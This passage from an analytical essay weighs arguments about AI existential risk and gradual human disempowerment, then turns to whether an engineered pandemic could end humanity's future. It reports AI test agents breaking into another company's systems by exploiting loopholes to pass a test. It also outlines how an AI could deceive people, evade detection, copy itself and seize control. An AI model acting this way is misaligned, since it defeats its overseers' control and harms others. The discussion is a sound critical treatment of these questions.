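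Several commenters argue that the problem would disappear if each person had AI that reliably did what they wanted, since people would ask it how to avoid a bad outcome. Others reply that people want incompatible things. Someone who prefers comfort now, or would rather not question a cherished belief, could have a perfectly obedient assistant and still end up worse off. One commenter borrows an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose that humans hold 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI 1%. If the AI devotes everything to gaining influence over the future and humans devote only a tenth, the AI's share of that influence will be

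0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9%.

This is a large loss, but it happens once and leaves humans with most of the influence. Humans would be completely disempowered only if something kept reducing their share.

### Ownership, votes, law and rival states

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes the idea that humanity could live comfortably off an AI economy simply by owning everything. Investors cannot easily buy a share of the whole economy when new kinds of business keep replacing old ones, and most people own very little. A commenter on the essay notes that only 7% of US tax returns include rental income, and that most of those people could not live on the rent. Ownership might still protect the rich for a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that it could freeze the distribution of wealth, so that people who entered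 the new economy without capital stayed poor forever.

It is less clear whether owners keep control as well as income. One of Kulveit's co-authors says that many chief executives hardly understand what goes on in their companies. His critic replies that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well, which is why people buy shares. Both observations fit present-day firms, where a badly treated shareholder can go to court.

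The protection therefore depends on a state that enforces the law. Voters could keep such a state on their side if they acted while officials, soldiers and companies still had to listen to them. But Astral Codex Ten points out that democracies share wealth partly out of self-interest, because national power depends on a strong economy. A state that no longer needed educated, healthy workers would lose that motive. It could still have others, such as habit, principle or fear of the voters, but no one knows how long these would last alone.

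Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people have resisted disruptive technology and changed its course. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and US film and television writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which would make a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

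This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the loss of influence as inevitable. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. A strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, so the timing of any resistance will matter more than its size.

Rival states are the best protection against a permanent dictatorship, because they can defeat it, shelter its opponents and show that people can live differently. But competition between them also speeds up the gradual loss of human influence, since a country that keeps people in charge of its army and economy may fall behind one that does not. A treaty to keep humans in key posts could reduce this pressure if each country could check that the others were complying. A world government could also reduce it, but would remove the rivals that make dictatorship fragile.

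### The point of no return

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence as it happens by tracking, for example, AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much widely consumed culture people still create. These measures could give warning, but none of them shows when the loss becomes irreversible, because people can hand over a great deal of work and still be able to take it back.

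At first, going back would only be expensive. A firm could rehire its staff, and a government could require human judges. Later, people might have lost the necessary skills, and switching off the machines that ran farms and power stations could cause famine. A determined society could still go back over decades by training people and replacing the machines, provided its government carried out the decision.

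The public's loss of influence becomes very hard to reverse once the government no longer depends on people for labor, revenue and soldiers. If machines provide all three and someone other than the public controls them, a majority that wants its influence back has no obvious way to get it. Under relative disempowerment, this could happen while most people were richer than ever and saw little reason to object.

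Gradual disempowerment also makes a coup easier, because each job that passes from a person to a machine removes someone who could have refused to take part. The co-author who answered critics online says he is interested in gradual disempowerment in good part because he believes it raises the risk of takeover. Automating the army would matter most, because once machines operate most of a country's weapons, whoever controls those machines can block any attempt to reverse the other changes. A rival country may then be the only force able to intervene.

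## Objections to treating AI as an existential concern

Thorstad and many other critics dispute particular steps in the argument for AI takeover. Other sceptics reject the whole concern. Some think that AI could never destroy humanity, or that it won't be able to for so long that there is no need to worry. Others argue that talk of extinction does harm now, because it draws attention away from present problems or helps AI companies. That objection could be right even if the danger were real, so it needs a separate answer.

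### Whether AI could kill everyone

In a 2025 study for the American research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They considered only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and did not count a collapse of civilisation with survivors as extinction.

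The RAND team first considered nuclear war. AI might cause one if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, or if it deceived the people who make those decisions or took control of the weapons. But even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive, because the explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The RAND report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes at length, found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

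Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction with a pathogen, an AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The report could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

The third route was deliberate geoengineering, meaning large-scale interference with the climate. Vermeer doubts that ordinary climate change could kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It adds that AI's part in such a scheme is unclear, since the hard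 part would be making the gases without anyone noticing.

The study is therefore less reassuring than its starting hypothesis. It ruled out one route, left one undecided and found a possible counterexample in the last. It also identified four things an AI would need on any route:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
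- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer says the attempt would fail without all four. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research that would also prevent lesser harms.

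Critics of the study reply that those who seize power seldom have to kill everyone first. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way would no longer need a weapon able to kill everyone at once, because it could use any method and would have unlimited time to find the last survivors. It might also take power without intending extinction and only later acquire a reason to kill people.

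This reply shifts the argument to whether AI could take control and keep it, a question the RAND team did not study. Their fourth requirement is still relevant, because an AI that still depended on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive. That makes a rapid extinction less likely and a period of human subjection more likely. It is also a problem for anyone who, like Dung, expects a takeover to end in extinction and relies on extinction to make the takeover permanent.

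In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly place the burden of proof on those who predict existential catastrophe. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, each of which needs its own explanation. A financial collapse or a regional war does not imply that everyone will die, because people live in many places and can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail.

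### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI as a normal technology alongside electricity and the internet, both of which transformed society. They reject the tendency of both optimists and pessimists to treat AI like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

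Their argument concerns both speed and control. In slides for a talk, Narayanan divides the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model; companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor; some people start using the product to make simple apps; and much later, society adapts to what has become possible. Most tests of AI measure only the first stage. Scores can improve overnight, but a hospital or ministry may take years to change how it works.

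According to Velikov's summary of the essay, humans owe their power to tools rather than to raw intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" incoherent once one separates what a system can do from the power it holds. People can limit that power in familiar ways, by auditing and monitoring a system, installing automatic cut-offs, and granting it only the access it needs for its task. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the control of AI to take up more and more of people's jobs. They also oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted hands because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure, a concern close to the worry about AI-enabled coups.

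Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this view through 2026. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from May on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, with a call not to skip "the hard work of AI governance". In June they argued that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. In August they reported, based on early evidence from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

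The blogger oliviahelens objects that their reasoning jumps from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, though she thinks their policy conclusions may still be right. This gap matters most for systems that have not yet become products, because slow adoption gives banks and hospitals time to prepare but offers no protection from a system still inside the company that built it. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, and no customer had adopted them.

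The interpretation of that incident is disputed. An article from the University of Sydney argues that OpenAI's models were only looking for security loopholes that would help them solve the test, and that the episode was a gross failure of security governance. This is a persuasive account of how the incident happened, and it fits the view of AI as a normal technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor rely on isolation, monitoring and limited access, and one of the most capable companies in the field failed to make these controls work. The incident strengthens their case for ordinary security measures, but it also gives less reason to expect that companies will apply them in time.

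Some sceptics expect people to have later chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Others point out that a superintelligent system would depend on people for energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, so humanity could reconsider at many points before then. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. They think the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence offer little protection, because such a system could hack, deceive and copy itself.

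Much of that answer follows from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this definition, so neither side has refuted the other. The two sides disagree about how much power an AI can gain through its intelligence when people deny it access.

Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, more promising. It would require people to recognise dangerous AI in advance and agree not to build it. They note that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in 2023. One of the paper's writers works for that institute. But by September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk, were backing calls to slow down. This is only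 modest evidence that the checkpoint would work, because backing such a call is much easier than being the first to slow down.

Another objection is that whatever danger AI poses comes from human failings. If AI can threaten humanity only through carelessness, greed or malice, then people should work on those failings, as they already have reason to do, and need not focus much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers who each act sensibly could still create a danger together. A defender of the objection could call that a human failing too, but then every technological disaster would count as one, and the advice to work on human failings would be too broad to be useful. Making it specific would require finding out which failings lead to the worst outcomes, which means studying those outcomes.

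### Whether the danger is too remote

In September 2026 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz in the New York Times report *AI could possibly end humanity* that "we are very far away" from such a catastrophe. He said that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions, it would be the virus, "no contest".

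Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, makes a similar comparison in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He calls biological warfare a real existential risk and AI a "made-up" one that people have absorbed from science fiction, and he likens it to an alien landing. In the New York Times report, the risk analyst James Hammitt explains the fear of AI psychologically. He says people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why many think flying is more dangerous than driving. In his account, AI provokes fear because it is new, poorly understood and seemingly beyond people's control.

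Hammitt's point explains why people might overestimate the risk from AI, but it can't show that they do. People have also underestimated some new risks, and when a danger is unprecedented, they have no past cases to correct their estimates against.

Etzioni compares two disasters that kill millions. Someone could agree with him about which is more likely today and still think AI is the greater threat to the long-term future, because a pandemic of that size would not be existential. The two risks are also less separate than he suggests, since AI could help someone create the virus he fears. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes this danger among others.

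The argument that the risk is remote rested partly on a slowdown that did not last. In 2025 Brookings, an American think tank, argued that language models were no longer improving exponentially, as they had in 2022 and 2023. It cited GPT-4.5, a "modest" advance that still made up answers about 37% of the time. Test results since then, including GPT-6 Astra's on learning in unfamiliar environments, have made this argument out of date. They do not refute Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who has long held that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence whatever their scores, because models can improve rapidly and still have a limit. But a low limit becomes harder to believe in with each year that models acquire abilities sceptics thought out of reach.

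Several prominent sceptics no longer base their case on AI being far off. Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investment banker, expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. Narayanan nevertheless puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" in Shapira's debate *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He reasons that no single system can take control of the future because many AI systems will compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. Such competition would restrain each system, but as Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees illustrates, it would not necessarily protect those who are too weak to take part.

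The events of 2026 have weakened the objection that the danger is remote more than any other. That objection still has some force as a point about timing. A government that must choose this year between pandemic surveillance and protection from an AI that nobody has built can reasonably ask how long each would take to prepare. If AI safety research needs a decade and the danger might arrive in fifteen years, waiting would be unwise even though the danger is distant.

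### Whether the claims are speculative

Critics object in several ways that fears about AI are speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and that putting numbers on speculation makes it look like knowledge. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when these fears first took shape there, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers "interpret all events in light of this story". Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, says the terms of the debate date from before modern AI took off and have not changed since.

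Some critics object that if each side can fit every observation to what it already believed, no observation tests those beliefs. The Hugging Face incident illustrates the problem. Many who already feared AI saw agents escaping human control, while Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, said it was no proof that AI had become an independent intelligence. The University of Sydney article attributes such fears to "anthropomorphic seduction", the illusion that a system that talks like us must have a mind like ours.

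People who predicted that AI agents would pursue goals in unintended ways made a riskier claim than those who noticed it afterwards, so the idea's age does not count against it. But a theory is weaker if it could also have explained the opposite result, and some versions of this one could. They treat misbehaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof only that the system is hiding its intentions, so no behaviour could be reassuring.

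Researchers can avoid this by testing the argument in parts. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe is not evidence for the whole path. To organize the question of control, they write

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*),

where *C*_AI is the capability of AI systems to cause serious consequences at time *t*, and *C*_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, limit and stop them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap *G* widens. Nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity, so the formula cannot yield a forecast. Nor does a widening gap prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may still have a margin to spare. Its use is to identify what one would have to observe. Evidence that developers detect and stop unauthorised actions more reliably with each generation of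 models would count against the fear, provided that outsiders could check it.

Some results of this kind already exist, such as the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed and OpenAI's permissions test, and they are mixed. If such findings can strengthen or weaken a belief, that belief is at least partly open to evidence.

Absolute denial of the danger can be just as hard to test. Shapira asked Prakash Narayanan whether he could imagine changing his mind after an incident far more shocking than the one at Hugging Face. Narayanan said that he already expects much crazier things to happen, and that he completely rules out the death of all humans. He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body for a silicon substrate, so whether he rules out doom depends partly on what he counts as doom.

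The objection still applies to the claim that a disaster would be permanent, because no experiment can confirm it. This is a reason to distrust precise figures, but a poor reason to treat the probability as zero, since no one knows that the disaster would be reversible either. People who plan for engineered pandemics worse than any in history face the same problem.

### Whether the concern distracts from present harms

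A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say predictions of catastrophe draw attention away from biased decisions, false information and lost privacy. This claim is testable because it is about the effects of a debate.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's current harms. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then measured their concern about different dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about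 current harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed supply of worry. It leaves open what happens in institutions, which are more constrained because a regulator cannot send the same inspector to two places at once and a foundation cannot spend the same grant twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

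Swoboda and colleagues looked in politics and business for signs that fear of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, and found none. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Searches for AI ethics held steady or grew, as did funding for organisations that work on it.

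This evidence has two weaknesses. A steady trend doesn't rule out that attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. The evidence also predates the autumn of 2026, when one researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off what Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* calls a "frenzied debate". Extinction was most likely to crowd out other subjects then, but nobody appears to have measured whether it did.

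*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one such connection, in which the social and political harms of existing AI make other existential risks worse. If so, work to reduce those harms would also protect the long-term future. The two aims will not always coincide, however, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from a model's training data may be valuable now but do little to prevent a takeover.

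The critics' strongest remaining objection is opportunity cost, which applies to any large cause. Money for AI safety might otherwise have gone to pandemic preparedness as easily as to research on biased algorithms. The objection therefore cannot settle the matter without a comparison of the causes.

### Whether the concern serves the industry

The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that when people who build AI warn that it could kill everyone, the warning flatters them. He says Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that a machine that could end the world is the greatest invention of all. He sees little difference between those who promise wonders and those who predict doom, because both proclaim the technology's great power. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat people inside the industry as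 the experts and label everyone else "sceptics". Thorstad adds that warnings about the distant future let companies appear responsible while they escape blame for present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that told legislators its product might end the world would invite strict regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which is hard to explain if the company wanted the public to be afraid. Many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction were academics with no stake in an AI company.

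Some of the people giving these warnings have left jobs in the industry. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". An argument from self-interest is weak against people who attack their former employers, though Ball is right that building a technology does not make someone an authority on its effects on society.

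*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) suggests that AI executives' calls to slow down may be self-serving, but also warns that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A company ahead of its rivals might gain from a rule that halted everyone's progress and still be right that the rule would make the world safer.

The events of 2026 have strengthened the suspicion about motives, because the companies that call for restraint are still releasing more powerful models, but they have also weakened the case that the danger is invented. OpenAI is very unlikely to have wanted its agents to break into another company, and outsiders can investigate the break-in without trusting any executive's opinion. Suspicion is more useful for judging the policies the companies ask for. A licence that only the largest developers could afford would benefit them whether or not AI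 was dangerous, whereas liability for the damage their agents do to others would be much harder to explain as a favour to them.

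## Whether a pandemic could destroy humanity's future

Some sceptics about AI, Etzioni and Kaplan among them, would sooner worry about a virus. But the argument that a virus could end humanity's prospects is also a chain of premises, and critics have attacked it as hard as they have attacked Carlsmith's. It runs roughly as follows:

- People can make a pathogen lethal and contagious enough to threaten the whole species.
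- Somebody releases it, deliberately or by accident.
- Medicine and public health fail to contain it.
- It reaches even isolated groups, and too few people survive to sustain a population.
- If enough people do survive, their descendants never rebuild civilisation.

Only one of the last two premises needs to hold, because a pandemic could destroy humanity's future either by leaving too few people to sustain a population or by leaving enough survivors who then never rebuild.

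Ord puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* lists this beside a far lower figure, 0.0002%, from Fodor's 2020 critical review of Ord's book. Fodor multiplies the chances that a suitable pathogen is possible at all (1%), that people learn to make it within a century (10%), that someone produces and releases it (20%), that public health fails in every major country (10%) and that medicine fails too (10%):

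0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002.

Ord's figure is more than 10,000 times higher. It includes unrecoverable collapse, whereas Fodor's covers only extinction, but that explains little of the gap unless collapse is thousands of times more likely than extinction. Fodor asks readers not to take his numbers very seriously, and his result depends heavily on his assumptions. If the chance that such a pathogen is possible were 50% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.01%, which is also the median superforecaster's figure in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. His 10% figures for quarantine failing and for medicine failing are probably linked, since a disease that got past every quarantine would leave less time to find a treatment. If medicine failed in half of those cases, the result would be five times higher again.

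### Past plagues and the survival record

No known pandemic has come close to ending civilisation everywhere. The Black Death is most commonly thought to have killed about a third of Europe's people, with credible estimates ranging from 25% to 60%, yet European societies carried on. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what might kill everyone.

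The worst recorded losses came in the Americas after European colonists arrived. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population, and 80,000 Hours reports that some communities may have lost 98%. Indigenous peoples survived, but many lost their states and land to the colonists. This history is reassuring about extinction but much less so about disempowerment, because the diseases had largely spared the colonists, who were there to take control.

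These cases are an imperfect guide to a worldwide plague. Before 1918, every great pandemic left a large part of humanity untouched, so none shows whether civilisation could recover without outside help. The death tolls are also uncertain, and 80,000 Hours suspects that historians tend to overestimate them. The Plague of Justinian in the sixth century supposedly killed millions, but a 2019 study by Mordechai and colleagues found that papyri and inscriptions show no break in administrative activity, and pollen shows no break in farming.

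Humanity's age offers a second kind of evidence. Over 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, a constant extinction risk of 10% a century would have left a survival chance of

0.9^2,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹².

With a risk of 0.001% a century, humanity would have had a 98% chance of surviving this long, so the lower figure fits the record far better. But a risk of 0.1% would have left about a 14% chance, which is too high to reject that risk confidently on this evidence alone. Extrapolating from past death tolls is no more precise. A curve fitted to annual pandemic deaths since 1500 can imply a yearly extinction risk of nearly 0.1% or almost none, depending on how many of the worst years the fit includes.

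Like our own survival, the record of other species suggests that natural disease is unlikely to cause human extinction. Infectious disease contributed to fewer than 4% of the known extinctions of plants and animals since 1500, and was not necessarily the main cause of those. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the primary cause of human extinction, though he thinks one could contribute to it alongside other disasters. The case that a pandemic could cause human extinction therefore depends almost entirely on pathogens that people make.

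### Whether such a pathogen is possible

Fodor's 1% figure rests on two observations. First, the deadliest contagious diseases known kill about 90% of the people they infect, which is still far from enough to destroy humanity's future. Second, a pathogen's properties are linked, so a change that makes it spread more easily may also make it less lethal or easier for the immune system to defeat. Designing around these trade-offs would take far more knowledge of biology than anyone has.

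His critics reply that natural selection favours spread rather than lethality, and a disease that kills its hosts too quickly may spread less. Pathogens deadlier than any that have evolved may therefore be physically possible, so the worst natural disease is a poor guide to the worst possible one. This is a good reason to think that 1% is too low. However, selection would continue after a release, and might favour milder variants of a pathogen designed to be as lethal as possible.

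Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because many people who work on these dangers won't explain in public why they think such a pathogen is feasible. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers to the field about information hazards, meaning facts that could help someone cause harm. The secrecy is sensible, but it means we would expect little published evidence even if the danger were real. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, even Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who argue for spending money on biosecurity, call human extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely, though they don't rule it out.

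### Who would release it

A pathogen that spreads by itself makes a poor weapon, because it can also infect the country that used it. It makes a poor deterrent too, because a state could hardly prove that it had a new pathogen without giving its rivals a chance to prepare, whereas it can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one.

Governments have built biological weapons despite their poor strategic value. The Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons intended to cause mass civilian casualties, and Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of people in China during the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention now prohibits such programmes, but ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it conceivable that some continue in secret. The weapons' poor strategic value is a better reason to doubt that a state would aim for extinction, since any government would want to protect at least its own people.

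A few groups have had wider ambitions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to wipe out everyone except its several thousand members. It tried to make a biological weapon, but its successful attacks were local and used a nerve agent. Successful biological attacks by other groups have been small. One in Oregon in 1984 infected more than 750 people, and anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five.

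In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that biological weapons are difficult to make. 80,000 Hours accepts that many past programmes, including state programmes, ran into practical problems that scientific knowledge alone did not solve. AI may remove some of these obstacles, but the work still requires a huge amount of manual laboratory work, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026).

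Ord worries that as more people gain access to a technique, the chance grows that one of them means harm. If *N* people are able to release a pathogen and each has a chance *q* of doing so in a given year, the yearly chance of a release is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If *q* is one in ten million, the chance of a release within a century is about 1% with a thousand capable people and about 63% with a hundred thousand. The calculation assumes that the newcomers are as likely to do harm as the people already able to, and it leaves out defence. Fodor objects that a larger pool of skilled people also contains more who will work on detection and cures, and that far more research goes into preventing disease than into causing it. Comparing the numbers on each side doesn't settle the dispute, because one attacker might do damage that thousands of defenders could not undo.

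A pandemic could also start by accident. In 1977 a strain of influenza appeared that was almost identical to one from 1950, which suggests that it came from a laboratory or a faulty vaccine trial. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory accidentally released anthrax, killing about 60 people. 80,000 Hours thinks a disastrous accident is more likely than a mass attack, but suspects that deliberate release is the greater danger overall because an attacker can choose the agent and try again. An accident could threaten the human species only if someone had first created a pathogen capable of doing so, and few well-intentioned researchers would have a reason to create one.

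### Whether every defence would fail

Deaths from infectious disease have fallen steeply, by about 90% in the United States during the twentieth century. Fodor infers from this that public health measures would probably keep even an extreme pathogen out of at least one country, which would be enough to prevent extinction. The inference is weaker for a disease unlike any that health services have faced, because much of the decline came from clean water, vaccines and drugs, and the last two usually work only against particular diseases.

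Physical barriers work against a wider range of pathogens, because a pathogen has to get into the body to infect anyone. A reusable respirator of the kind 80,000 Hours recommends typically filters out 99% of particles and can last more than ten years in storage. Such equipment could let essential workers keep doing their jobs while scientists looked for a treatment. Many countries don't have enough of it in stock.

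A pandemic could also kill people it never infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a scenario by Gopal and colleagues in which disease disrupts food, water, power and policing until civilisation collapses. Fodor doubts that famine or war would kill the remaining survivors, because fewer people would share the stored food and devastated states would struggle to fight. He is probably right about the first year or so, but once the stored food ran out, people who had always bought their food would have to grow it without fuel, fertiliser or experience.

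### From 99.99% to everyone

A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000, which the RAND team thought more than enough to revive the species. Fodor takes 7,000 as the smallest viable population, near the upper end of the figures that Ord cites. To leave fewer than that, the pandemic and its aftermath would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. That would mean killing about 99% of the 800,000 survivors as well.

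How survivors are distributed matters as much as how many there are. If the only survivors were the one person in ten thousand who happened to be resistant to the disease, there would be about 800,000 of them worldwide, but only about a hundred in a city of a million. Most would have lost everyone they knew, and they might never find the survivors in the next city. If the same number of people instead lived in communities that the disease had never reached, they would still have families, tools and leaders. Nearly all of them might live, and several of these communities could each be large enough to continue the species alone.

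*People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* makes isolation the centre of its case. It assumes that longtermism is correct and accepts that biotechnology could cause major global catastrophes, but doubts that it poses a significant risk of extinction. Suppose that 20 viable groups are isolated from the world and from one another, and that the disease has an 80% chance of reaching each. If these chances are independent, the disease reaches all 20 with a probability of

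0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%.

The weak point here is the assumption that the groups are independent, as it was for voting copies of an AI. If all the groups depended on the same supply ships, one infected crew could reach several of them, and an attacker who wanted to kill everyone could seek them out. The groups would also have to stay isolated for as long as the disease circulated outside. This is feasible with an ordinary pathogen, which runs short of hosts once most people have died or become immune.

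### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Population growth would not be the main obstacle. If *S* survivors multiply at a steady yearly rate *g*, they return to a population of *P* after

*t* = ln(*P*/*S*) / *g* years.

At 1% growth a year, 800,000 people would become eight billion in about 920 years. At 0.1%, which is faster than the world's population usually grew before industrialization, it would take about 9,200 years. Starting from 7,000 people at the slower rate, it would take about 14,000 years. Any of these delays would be dreadful to live through, but even the longest is 1.4% of the million years that Ord says a typical species lasts.

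The evidence on whether survivors could rebuild civilisation is indirect. Several peoples in different parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so it seems to come fairly readily in a stable climate. This makes it less likely that survivors would get stuck without farming, even though humans lived that way for most of their history. Survivors would also start with domesticated plants and animals, books, and the refined metal in abandoned cities. Forethought guesses that another species would probably rebuild civilisation if humans died out, which implies still more confidence in humans, who would already have language and tools.

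Industrial recovery is less certain. Industry began in one region and spread before any other society could develop it independently, so there is only one example to learn from. The first industrial economies also relied on coal near the surface, much of which people have since burned. Survivors could use wood, water power and the remaining coal, but nobody knows whether these would be enough or how much longer industrialization would take. If the world remained agricultural until humans died out, that would be an unrecoverable collapse in Ord's sense, even if people lived well.

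Survivors would have a long time to succeed, unless something killed them first. If they have a yearly chance *r* of starting a lasting recovery and a yearly chance *e* of dying out, the chance that they die out before they recover is approximately

*e* / (*e* + *r*).

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated from the survival of our genus so far that natural hazards cause extinction with a probability below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, survivors with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of starting to recover would die out before recovery began about 1% of the time. A few scattered groups would be much more vulnerable than our ancestors were as a whole. If their yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 20,000, they would die out before recovery began a third of the time. The years just after the collapse matter most, because the population is then at its smallest and people are still learning to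 live without machines.

A pandemic that killed 99.99% of humanity would probably not be an existential catastrophe, though the risk of permanent loss could still be far too large to ignore. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the most plausible routes to extinction combine one or more pathogens with other disasters. A great war is an obvious example of such a disaster, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the risk of a pathogen being released would be especially high during one.

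### What Thorstad disputes

Humanity would still face later dangers if a pandemic were prevented. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that estimates of the value of preventing extinction often leave out these remaining risks. Thorstad also argues that such estimates treat a reduction in one period's risk as a reduction for all time, and don't account for how populations actually change.

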